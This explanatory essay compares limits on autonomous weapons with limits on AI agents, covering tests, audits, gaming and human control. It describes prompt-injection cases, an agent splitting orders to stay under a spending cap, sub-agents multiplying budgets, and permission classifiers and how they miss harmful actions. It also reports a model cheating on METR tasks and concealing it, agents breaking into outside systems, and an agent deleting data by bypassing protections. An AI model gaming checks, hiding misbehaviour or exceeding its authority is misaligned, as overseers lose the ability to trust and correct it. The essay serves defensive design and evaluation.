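Tests need limits of their own. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its models reach real organisations. Before running a test in an isolated environment, testers should try to connect to an outside address from inside it.

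Military crews need to rehearse the whole procedure, including the words people use. An exercise with simulated missiles might have shown that "bring your launchers to ready" causes a battery in automatic mode to fire. According to Hawley's 2007 study, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Rehearsals like these can reveal limits that fail in ordinary use or confusion, but finding out whether an agent will deliberately work around a limit takes different tests.

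### Publishing inquiries into software incidents

According to the Ministry of Defence, the British armed forces investigated after a serious accident and then gave Parliament a non-technical summary.

The six-page summary of the Tornado inquiry is public and lists the factors the investigators accepted, the factors they ruled out and the changes they wanted.

The public accounts of the PocketOS deletion come mainly from the two companies involved, and they stress different causes. Crane blames Cursor's safeguards and Railway's design. Abdelwahab writes that Railway had already built protections, but the agent bypassed them by using an older route. An independent investigator could establish whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token in April, which would help other Railway customers.

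A software inquiry could follow the pattern of the British one. It would record which limits were in force, who set them and why, what the logs show and who has to make each change. It should also look beyond the person closest to the mistake. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order to bring the launchers to ready, though Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the reprimand was undeserved because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

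Military inquiries are too slow to copy exactly. The Tornado summary took 14 months and Central Command's F/A-18 summary took 20. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the Navy released its investigation into the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which had fired on two friendly jets a year earlier and hit one. The investigators called the incident entirely avoidable and found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Railway announced its 48-hour delay on 1 May, a week after the deletion. A software company could publish the fix within days and the full findings a few months later.

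### Auditing weapon limits routinely

Weapon users could borrow the practice of regular permission audits, which can find loose limits before an accident happens. A staff could start by comparing each weapon's target class with the threats present. In 2003, this comparison would have shown that Patriot's criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles that Iraq wasn't known to have. Narrowing the criteria is risky because an enemy may acquire a new missile, so the staff should repeat the comparison whenever intelligence changes.

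The staff could also replay recorded flights of friendly aircraft through the weapon's recognition software and count the matches. Before the war's first launch, this test might have shown that the software classified ordinary descents into the Kuwaiti base as incoming missiles. The test requires no enemy activity, and it measures how much the target class leaves open, as the count of open lines does for the stock list.

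Search times can also show that a time limit is too loose. Suppose 20 of the brigade's munitions have found their radars, all within the first 15 minutes of a 40-minute window. The other 25 minutes may be unnecessary, but 20 searches is a small sample. Even if 14% of successful searches take longer than 15 minutes, 20 in a row would all finish within that time about 5% of the time. The commander could cut the window to 25 minutes, keep recording the search times and shorten it again if the pattern holds.

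## Testing whether limits can be gamed

A limit of the right size can still fail if someone takes advantage of it. An opponent can do this from outside, which is called exploitation, as when a radar crew switches off its transmitter until the munition runs out of time. The limited system can also follow a rule literally while defeating its purpose, as when the purchasing agent buys a €700 pump in two halves. Researchers call this reward hacking when the system learned the shortcut from training that rewards a measured score. Today's munitions mainly face exploitation, while AI agents can have both problems.

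### North of the Yalu

In the Korean War, UN pilots had orders not to attack targets across the Yalu River, the border between North Korea and Chinese Manchuria. According to the National Museum of the USAF's *MiG Alley*, the purpose was to prevent a wider war. Large formations of MiG-15 fighters waited beyond the border, dived on UN aircraft that came near, and tried to escape back across it when they got into trouble.

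The opponents also exploited a time limit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MiG Alley* (2010) explains that American F-86 Sabres flew about 200 miles to reach the area and had fuel to stay for about 20 minutes. The MiG pilots could stay on the ground until the Sabres approached. The Americans responded by staggering their patrols so that each one arrived before the last had to leave.

The border rule barred the Sabres from crossing even in "hot pursuit", but pilots regularly did. The Air Force fully punished only one pilot, after Swiss observers on their way to the peace talks happened to see his dogfight deep inside China.

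The limit was still useful. MiGs based in Manchuria did not bomb UN bases or pursue damaged Sabres over the Yellow Sea, and the United States had warned that massed attacks on UN forces would bring attacks on the bases they came from. Sabres also shot down about seven MiGs for each Sabre lost, according to later studies cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine. A commander who finds an enemy sheltering just outside an engagement box should therefore check why the edge is there. If it keeps the munition away from a hospital, it may be worth letting the enemy shelter there. If a planner just followed a grid line, the commander can move the edge.

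### Silent radars and decoys

In the 1999 Kosovo war, Serbian crews kept their radars off for long periods to avoid NATO's anti-radar missiles. This also hampered their own missiles, because a silent radar can't guide them. If the brigade only needs its aircraft to cross the valley safely, 40 minutes of silence may be enough. The brigade could launch three munitions timed to arrive 40 minutes apart, like the Sabre patrols, to keep the crew silent for two hours or destroy the radar if it transmits.

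Decoys exploit both the target class and the limit on engagements. Suppose the enemy places three cheap transmitters in the box, each sending the same signal as the radar. If the munition is equally likely to reach any of the four first, it has a 25% chance of destroying the radar and otherwise wastes its only warhead. A decoy near houses could also draw the attack towards civilians.

The Department of Defense requires a new senior review if the expected countermeasures differ enough from those considered earlier to put the weapon outside its previous approval. For weapons that use AI, tests must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. Both rules depend on someone noticing new countermeasures, so the department also requires monitoring after the weapon enters service.

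### Planted instructions

An outsider can exploit an agent without breaking any of its limits. In a prompt injection, planted text leads the agent to misuse authority it legitimately holds, so Surapani and colleagues treat the attack as borrowed authority. The possible harm depends on what the agent can do at that moment, not on how sophisticated the text is.

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without telling it that the task was read-only, and the payment tool accepts the sub-agent's valid credential. The payment service can identify the agent that called it but can't detect that a stranger's message prompted the call.

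The read-only limit should have stayed with the task. Surapani and colleagues also recommend that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should lose its standing permission to make changes and need new authorization for each one.

An owner can't just forbid an agent to follow instructions it finds, because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a tool's documentation is outside text that the agent must follow to use the tool. They compare the problem to a web browser running scripts from other sites. A browser usually knows where each script came from and restricts what it can reach, but current agents lack reliable versions of both protections. CaMeL is one attempt to supply the missing information by tracking data sources.

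### Why an agent may look for a way round

A munition with fixed logic has no step that looks for another way to reach the target when a check fails, so testers can concentrate on faults in the checks and on what an enemy might do.

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so if a shortcut earns the same score as honest work, training can strengthen the shortcut. The agent chooses its own steps and may use a similar shortcut on a task outside its training. Surapani and colleagues take this behaviour, called reward hacking, as a reason to enforce authorization outside the model.

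A weapon that planned its own attacks could develop the same problem. If developers trained its planner with a score for each target destroyed, it might learn to attack a doubtful match in the last minute of its window, because an unused warhead would earn nothing. Every attack could still satisfy the limits on time, area and signal tolerance. Testers could look for this by checking whether attacks cluster just before the window closes.

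### How the scoring of cheating changed a result

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not settle on one estimate of the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

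| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. METR considers none of the estimates robust. It detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, but it believes the prompts and exact task wording can affect the rate. The figures come from software tasks, so the workshop owner can't use them to estimate how often a purchasing agent would split an order.

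METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had also caught incidents and OpenAI had shared them. A later model that cheated less might be better behaved or might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Such behaviour can also extend beyond a test, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

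### Splitting an order

If the order tool accepted any part the agent named, the agent could buy the pump's two €350 half-kits in separate orders. Each order would pass the €400 cap, so the owner would never be asked about a €700 purchase that the cap was meant to catch.

The weekly total of €2,000 limits how much the agent can spend this way, but it doesn't detect the split. To detect it, a program has to add up related orders. The owner could set a second cap of €600 per job. The first half-kit would pass, and the second would bring the job to €700 and go to the owner for approval. A job that needs a €350 gearbox and €150 of seals would still go through. The order tool described earlier also closes the loophole, by taking part numbers directly from the job sheet.

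Human buyers also cluster below thresholds. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) examines purchases by Colombian public bodies just under the value that requires a tender. To test whether buyers were splitting larger purchases, the study looked for other purchases by the same body, in the same product family, within 45 days. Purchases in the last 5% below the threshold were no more likely than much smaller ones to have such a match. They were slightly more likely to have one from the same supplier, by 0.6 percentage points on a base of 2.0%. By this measure, splitting explained little of the clustering.

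Colombian law allows later additions of up to half a contract's original value, and 48.9% of the contracts just below the threshold received one, compared with 44.1% of those just above it. An addition of more than a few per cent takes a contract from just below the threshold to above it after the procedure has been chosen.

The workshop owner should therefore apply the €400 cap to the final charge, including anything the supplier adds later. The owner can also count the orders between €380 and €400. If there are 12, and only three between €360 and €380, the cap may be affecting what the agent buys. A supplier that knows the cap may also price its parts just below it, so clustering doesn't prove gaming.

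### Sub-agents with fresh limits

An agent can also exceed a total cap, deliberately or not, by passing work to sub-agents that each start with a new allowance. Running several copies of the agent that each keep their own count has the same effect.

A signed credential doesn't necessarily prevent this. *AIP* (2026) describes a protocol in which one agent can give another a token with a spending ceiling. The service that checks the token doesn't track what the holder has already spent, and the protocol leaves that to the program that runs the agents. Ten valid tokens for €400 could therefore authorize €4,000.

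There are several ways to make sub-agents share one limit:

- **Reserve the money.** In *AESP* (2026), a sub-agent's limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and the system also deducts the sub-agent's spending from the parent. A person has to sign the policy for each new sub-agent.
- **Lend it.** In *L3M* (2026), a parent can't lend more than it has left. The system refuses an excessive request instead of reducing it to fit, and the loan returns to the parent when the sub-agent finishes.
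- **Pass on the spending so far.** Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, requires each sub-agent to start with its parent's used budget already counted against it. If the purchasing agent has spent €700 of its €2,000, a sub-agent can spend at most €1,300.

Muruaga's proof covers a single chain of delegation. If two sub-agents work side by side, the owner should check that their spending counts toward the same total, because otherwise each might spend the remaining €1,300.

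A shared count can still fail if two sub-agents read it at the same moment, because both see €400 left and both spend it. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets for computation, and links 11 incidents in the wider catalogue to races of this kind. The cases come from public bug reports, so they don't show how common overruns are. In Khan's tests, unprotected sub-agents overspent in all 30 runs, but none overspent in 30 runs with a lock that made each one wait its turn to update the count.

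Returning unused money creates another risk. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two payments:

1. The main agent gives one payment each to sub-agents A and B, and B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controlling program assumes that A has failed and returns its allowance to the shared budget.
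4. B spends the returned allowance, and then A's original payment goes through. The agents have made three payments.

Zhu and Wang count an uncertain payment against the budget until the payment service gives reliable evidence of what happened, and a timeout isn't enough. If the evidence never arrives, the owner loses the use of that part of the budget, but the agents can't spend it twice. The method works only if every payment goes through a gateway that checks the records of these charges.

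### Records that outlast a session

A limit that applies per session can reset whenever the agent restarts. If the workshop's program restarts the agent each morning and counts only that day's orders, the agent can spend €10,000 over five days despite a weekly cap of €2,000. The card issuer or a ledger outside the agent should keep the running total.

*FactGate* (2026) applies this idea to data. It keeps one ledger for a task and all its descendant tasks, so creating sub-agents doesn't increase the data allowance. In the current version, a person must approve every descendant, which limits how fast their number can grow.

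If an agent copies planted text into its notes on Monday, on Thursday it may mistake that text for its own earlier conclusion. The program should store the source of each note and not let a note from a web page determine a payee or an address. Muruaga's model assumes that attackers can't act across sessions, so an owner whose agent keeps notes needs this protection as well.

### Trials against an opponent

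A trial should include someone whose job is to defeat the limits, preferably someone who didn't write them. For the munition, a team that knows the box, the window and the target class could play the radar crew. The team could switch its transmitter off, move it and set out decoys while the staff record every wrong attack and every wasted flight. The staff should repeat the trial with a team that doesn't know the limits, because the difference in results shows how much the attack depends on keeping them secret.

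Testers can plant instructions and see whether an agent's model follows them, but a good result may only mean that the model didn't follow that particular wording. Muruaga assumes that the attack has already worked. The test inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so only the enforcer can stop it. The enforcer records earlier actions and blocks dangerous combinations, such as reading confidential documents and then sending a message outside the company.

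On AgentDojo, this cut the success rate of data theft to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the type of task. A further check, which compared each action with the task the user had declared, reduced successful destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and successful manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Muruaga's enforcer does not check the arguments of every call, so a harmful call that resembles the declared task can still pass. The protection also reduced agents' success at ordinary work by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

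Muruaga also assumes that attackers can see which actions succeed and which fail. Trials should therefore allow many attempts and measure how soon the owner notices them. The workshop's program could suspend the agent and alert the owner after five refused orders in a day.

### Scoring the outcome as well as the rule

To look for reward hacking, testers can set tasks that the agent can't finish within its limits. They might write 100 job sheets that each need a part costing more than €400, and run them with a test supplier and test money. The right response is to ask the owner. If the agent asks in 60 cases, splits the order in 25 and gives up in 15, it has broken no payment rule, so a test that checked only payment rules would give it full marks.

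As in METR's evaluation, the success rate depends on how testers count the split orders. It is 85% if they count them as successes, 60% if they count them as failures and 80% if they discard them. Testers should count them as failures, because the owner never approved the purchase. They should also report the number of split orders separately, because a single average would not distinguish an agent that gives up from one that works around the cap.

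To score the outcome, a tester should compare the job sheet, the order and the final charge, and ask whether the owner would have approved. The agent's own report isn't enough evidence, especially since METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed misbehaviour.

A test that finds no splits doesn't show that the agent never splits orders. An agent that splits 3% of orders over the cap still has about a 5% chance of splitting none in 100 trials. The workshop has about 24 such orders a year, so at that rate it would have a roughly even chance of at least one split in a year. Testers should use the instructions and tools of the real job, since wording can change the rate, and repeat the trials after any change of model. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment, so an artificial-looking trial may not predict how an agent behaves at work.

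### Keeping some limits undisclosed

Secrecy can make limits harder to exploit. A radar crew has to stay silent longer if it doesn't know that the munition's window is 40 minutes and that it could switch its transmitter back on at minute 41. The workshop owner could likewise tell the agent about the €400 cap but not how many refusals trigger an alert or which orders the owner will check by hand.

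The main objection to secret limits is that they are harder to review. An outsider can't judge whether a commander's box was reasonable without seeing it, and an owner who disputes a purchase needs to know which rules were in force. The Department of Defense requires the technology and data in its weapons to be auditable by "relevant personnel", which lets the department keep limits secret from an enemy but not from its own reviewers. Secret limits also tend to become known, because an opponent who sees enough refusals can work out where the limit is. Saltzer and Schroeder included open design among their eight principles for this reason, arguing that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers not knowing how it works.

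An owner or commander can keep a limit secret from opponents and still make it reviewable. Before the task, whoever sets the limit gives a sealed copy to a named reviewer and publishes a digest of the file. The digest is calculated with a secret random number so that nobody can use it to guess the contents. After the task, the reviewer can check that the limit was the one originally approved. The hard limits should still hold if the secret leaks, so the sealed part should contain only additions such as random checks and alert thresholds.

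## Dealing with limits that are too tight

A limit that no opponent can game may still fail because the people working under it remove it. Suppose the workshop owner, worried about fraud, cuts the purchasing agent's cap from €400 per order to €100. The agent places about 20 orders a week, and half of them now need approval. In the first week, tractors stand idle while the owner is out on a farm and not answering messages. By the third week, the owner approves orders on a phone without opening the job sheets. In the fifth week, the owner raises the cap to €2,000 to stop the messages, so a single mistaken order can now use up the whole week's allowance.

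Saltzer and Schroeder had this problem in mind when they included psychological acceptability among their eight principles. This principle requires protection to be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

### Approving by habit

The best records of this pattern come from coding agents. For a long time, Claude Code asked users for permission by default before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

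Careful users would also approve most commands, because most are harmless. If 3 commands in 100 were dangerous and users refused exactly those, the approval rate would also be 97%. But many users had stopped reviewing commands altogether. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

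People outside the company describe the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About 48% of those surveyed said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% approved by default. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably worse. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. That does more damage than a single careless approval, because it removes the limit for every later call to the tool.

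The prompts are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

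One remedy is to ask for permission less often. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, which would take a developer from 200 prompts a day to 32.

### What people and a classifier caught

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then tested auto mode, a setting in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, on the same commands.

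| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

These figures come from the vendor, which was about to make the product the default. The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs, so a mistake had no consequences for them. The published results also don't include how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Even testers early in a session approved five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

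People did much better in a study with fewer and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount. The two studies also involved different kinds of mistakes, since an unwanted lounge pass is unlike a deleted database, so they don't show how much of the difference in results comes from the prompts.

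Yan also tested standing rules as a way to reduce the number of prompts. A second group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group blocked only 97 of 245 unwanted actions (39.6%). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Yan assigned extra participants to this group late in the study, so the comparison isn't fully random. Still, an owner can't assume that writing rules in advance will make later approvals more careful.

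### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview in March 2026. It became the default for several subscription plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, but sessions that run without a user and those set up for health data still started in manual mode.

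Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents. The classifier is a separate language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the tool results, which might contain planted instructions.
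4. The classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it considers the action again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most false alarms.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.

In auto mode, Claude Code hands the decision back to the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the session. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants one of those has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

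On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, when one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the code's shared history.

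Anthropic writes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What a critic would want tested

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with all checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to stop, and the result is mainly evidence about the models.

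Simon Willison, the programmer whose two-model design CaMeL builds on, wants more independent confirmation. Willison (2026) gives the example of a malicious third-party package that comes with instructions for running its tests. Running tests is usually part of the job, so a classifier that compares each action with the user's request would be unlikely to flag it.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run one of the project's own tools, and the tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same files, request and command but a harmless tool. In auto mode, where a classifier can block commands, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the classifier blocked a needed command in 3.9% of the safe twins. With different agent software and no approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended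 in harm.

The researchers used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so the figures don't describe the product as Anthropic sells it. They were also promoting a rival system. The weakness they found is still real, because the command's text is identical in both twins.

Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, without network access. A program lists what changed, a language model judges the list against the user's request, and Caper keeps the changes or rolls them back. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the twins. The same model without the list blocked 61.8% of them. Better evidence therefore reduced both kinds of error. Caper can't undo an effect outside the copy, such as a payment, and the researchers didn't test it against attackers who knew how it worked.

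Anthropic's classifier most often went wrong on consent, so ambiguous requests also need testing by outsiders. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode with requests that left the target or scope unclear.

### Air strikes in Afghanistan

Armed forces face the same pressure to loosen limits, and lives are at stake either way. In May 2009, a US air strike killed dozens of civilians in the Afghan village of Granai. That July, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force there, told his officers to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. He made an exception for troops who had no other way to defend themselves.

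The table compares the number of weapons US-led aircraft released, rounded to the nearest hundred, with the number of civilians who died in air strikes, as counted by the UN mission in Afghanistan.

| Year | Rules | Weapons released | Civilians killed from the air | Deaths per 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Before the directive | 5,100 | 552 | 11 |
| 2009 | Tightened in July | 4,200 | 359 | 9 |
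| 2010 | Tight | 5,100 | 171 | 3 |
| 2016 | Tight | 1,300 | 250 | 19 |
| 2017 | Loosened by October | 4,400 | 295 | 7 |
| 2018 | Loose | 7,400 | 536 | 7 |
| 2019 | Loose | 7,400 | 700 | 9 |

Between 2008 and 2010, deaths fell by 69% while aircraft released about as many weapons, so a drop in bombing can't explain the change. The directive probably explains part of it, though the force also gained many more ground troops in those years.

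Soldiers complained that the rules left them exposed. In September 2009, insurgents ambushed American advisers and Afghan troops at Ganjgal, near the Pakistani border, and headquarters refused or delayed their calls for artillery and air support. Five Americans and several Afghans died. Investigators blamed poor leadership at the battalion's headquarters. After taking over, General David Petraeus reissued the directive in August 2010 and barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without his approval. Some officers further down had added a margin of safety to a rule that already had one. When a limit seems too tight, it helps to check whether the problem is the written limit or someone's cautious reading of it.

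By 2017, US forces could generally attack the Taliban only close to US or Afghan troops. That October, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told Congress that he had removed this requirement. Between 2016 and 2018, the number of weapons released rose more than fivefold and civilian deaths doubled.

The fall in deaths per weapon over the same period doesn't show that pilots took more care under looser rules. The UN's count of deaths includes those from Afghan air force strikes, but the count of weapons excludes theirs, which inflates the rate, especially for 2016. The looser rule caused part of the rise in strikes by permitting more targets, but the new strategy also brought more troops and aircraft. A commander who wants to know the harm from a looser rule therefore has to look at total deaths as well as deaths per strike.

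### Delay as a risk

The Pentagon has recently loosened limits on defence against drones, which have repeatedly flown over US bases without permission. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* explains that a December 2025 memorandum replaced about ten older ones that no longer fitted the threat. According to Smith (2026, *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*), the memorandum also removed a limit that tied commanders' counter-drone action to the boundary of their installation.

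A further memo by Secretary Pete Hegseth, dated 28 September 2026, covers the approvals a unit needs before it can use counter-drone equipment, such as safety, legal and radio-frequency reviews. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk. According to ExecutiveGov, it also requires every approval hurdle to have a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. Where tests point to low or manageable risk, officials issue interim or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues.

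Under the corrected counter-drone guidance of 5 November, officials are to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Neither version of the guidance authorises shooting, and according to the department's press release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the rules on operational use don't change.

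Counting delay as a risk corrects a bias, because officials take the blame for accidents with equipment they approved but seldom for a drone that nobody could stop. Named owners and signed reasons also make a bad refusal easier to find. But the memo may overcorrect. An official who refuses a request must now sign an explanation and report to the task force, while the published rules require nothing similar for an approval. This gives an overworked official an incentive to approve a doubtful request, much like a developer facing the 200th permission prompt of the day. Requiring a one-line reason for approvals too would make the two choices equally easy.

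### Loosening without abandoning the limit

People often remove a limit entirely when it is too tight. Several intermediate steps are available, and each leaves a component or a person able to block an action.

Wider limits are easiest to justify for reversible actions. Claude Code allows edits inside the project because the user can undo them, and Railway's 48-hour delay makes a deletion reversible. The workshop could raise the cap to €800 for parts that suppliers take back and keep it at €400 for hoses cut to length. An attack can't be undone, so this reasoning doesn't justify wider limits on a commander's use of the munition, but it does apply to earlier steps such as reconnaissance flights.

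Temporary elevation raises a limit for a named task or period, then restores it automatically. For example, the card issuer could allow €800 per order during the three weeks of harvest. The agent may ask for the higher limit but must not be able to grant it. The brigade can temporarily raise the munition's limits only before radio contact ends.

An exception can also be narrow and have an end date. *Options, Not Clicks* describes ConLeash, a system that turns "Always Allow" into permission within a boundary, such as one folder. Participants still avoided repeated prompts, and the limit continued to apply outside the boundary. The workshop could add a fifth supplier until the end of the month. If the owner renews the same exception three times, the limit is wrong and the owner should change it openly.

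Logged emergency access covers cases that nobody foresaw. Many hospitals let doctors open the records of patients who aren't theirs if they give a reason, and privacy staff check the log afterwards. Engineers call this breaking the glass. The self-defence exception in McChrystal's directive served a similar purpose. In the workshop, a mechanic could use a sealed card with a €1,000 limit when the owner can't be reached, and each use would alert the owner. Only a person should be able to invoke emergency access, because an agent that can declare an emergency can get around every other limit. If mechanics use the card every week, the ordinary cap is too low.

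### Friction worth keeping

Some interruptions are useful. A pause before an irreversible act gives new information time to arrive, such as a call from the farmer who has just sold the tractor. Every refusal an attacker meets also gives the owner a chance to notice the attack.

People use their judgement when a decision matters. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of those rejections were probably about taste, but they show that users read the plans. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 22% refused to give blanket permission at all. So an owner can drop prompts for harmless steps and give more attention to a few decisions about whole plans and irreversible actions.

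The share of refusals that were mistaken is a poor guide to which refusals to drop. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions by an agent are dangerous. At the rates Anthropic reports, the full classifier would block about 8 of the 10, along with 40 harmless actions, so five refusals in six would be false. That may still be worthwhile if a false refusal leads to one retry and a missed dangerous action destroys a database. Without its second check, the classifier would catch one more dangerous action but block about 800 more harmless ones, and users would soon switch it off.

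The workshop owner can do the same calculation. Each year, about 24 orders exceed the €400 cap. Suppose the owner approves 22 of them and refuses two that would have wasted €1,000 in total. If each approval takes two minutes, the cap takes up 44 minutes of the owner's time a year and should stay. If each wait idles a tractor for a day at €300, the 22 delays cost €6,600, and the owner should loosen the cap or let someone else approve orders.

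That calculation needs a record of which refusals were right, and the owner can collect one in several ways:

- Review a sample of refused orders a week later, when it is clearer whether the part was needed.
- Write pairs of test orders, like the safe twins, in which one should pass and the other shouldn't. Refusals of both suggest that the check is reacting to appearances.
- Slip an occasional bad order in among the requests to see whether the person approving still reads them.
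- Let the person refusing say whether the problem is this order or the whole approach, as Salerno and colleagues suggest, so that the agent doesn't come back with the same gearbox from another supplier.

Human reviewers need checking as well. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rate shifted noticeably, 65% came to approve more. Reviewers also scrutinised the code less. The paper suggests rotating reviewers and having a second person look at long runs of approvals.

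A military staff can learn from refused strikes if it keeps the recordings. Officers who took no part in the decisions could watch video from a sample of these strikes, judge whether each attack would have hit its intended target, and see who else was nearby. The counter-drone task force will receive signed explanations of refusals, which could serve the same purpose if somebody later checks what each refused system did elsewhere.

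## Judging whether the limits keep a human in control

Suppose every limit on the munition works. The commander sized the box carefully, a separate timer enforces the window, and nobody has loosened either. Fifty minutes after launch, the munition detects a matching signal and dives, but nobody in the brigade knows that an attack has begun or where in the valley the warhead will land. This is common with autonomous weapons. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, the person who activates one may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

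The commander made many decisions before launch, but people disagree about whether those decisions amount to controlling the attack. If approving sound limits is enough, the commander's duty largely ends when the link to the weapon is lost. If it isn't, the commander needs a way to act on new information, or has to keep such weapons out of places where conditions could change.

### Theories of meaningful human control

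Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It started with two cases that it expected almost everyone to reject. In one, a machine applies force with no human control. In the other, a person presses the fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, so they take part in the attacks without controlling them.

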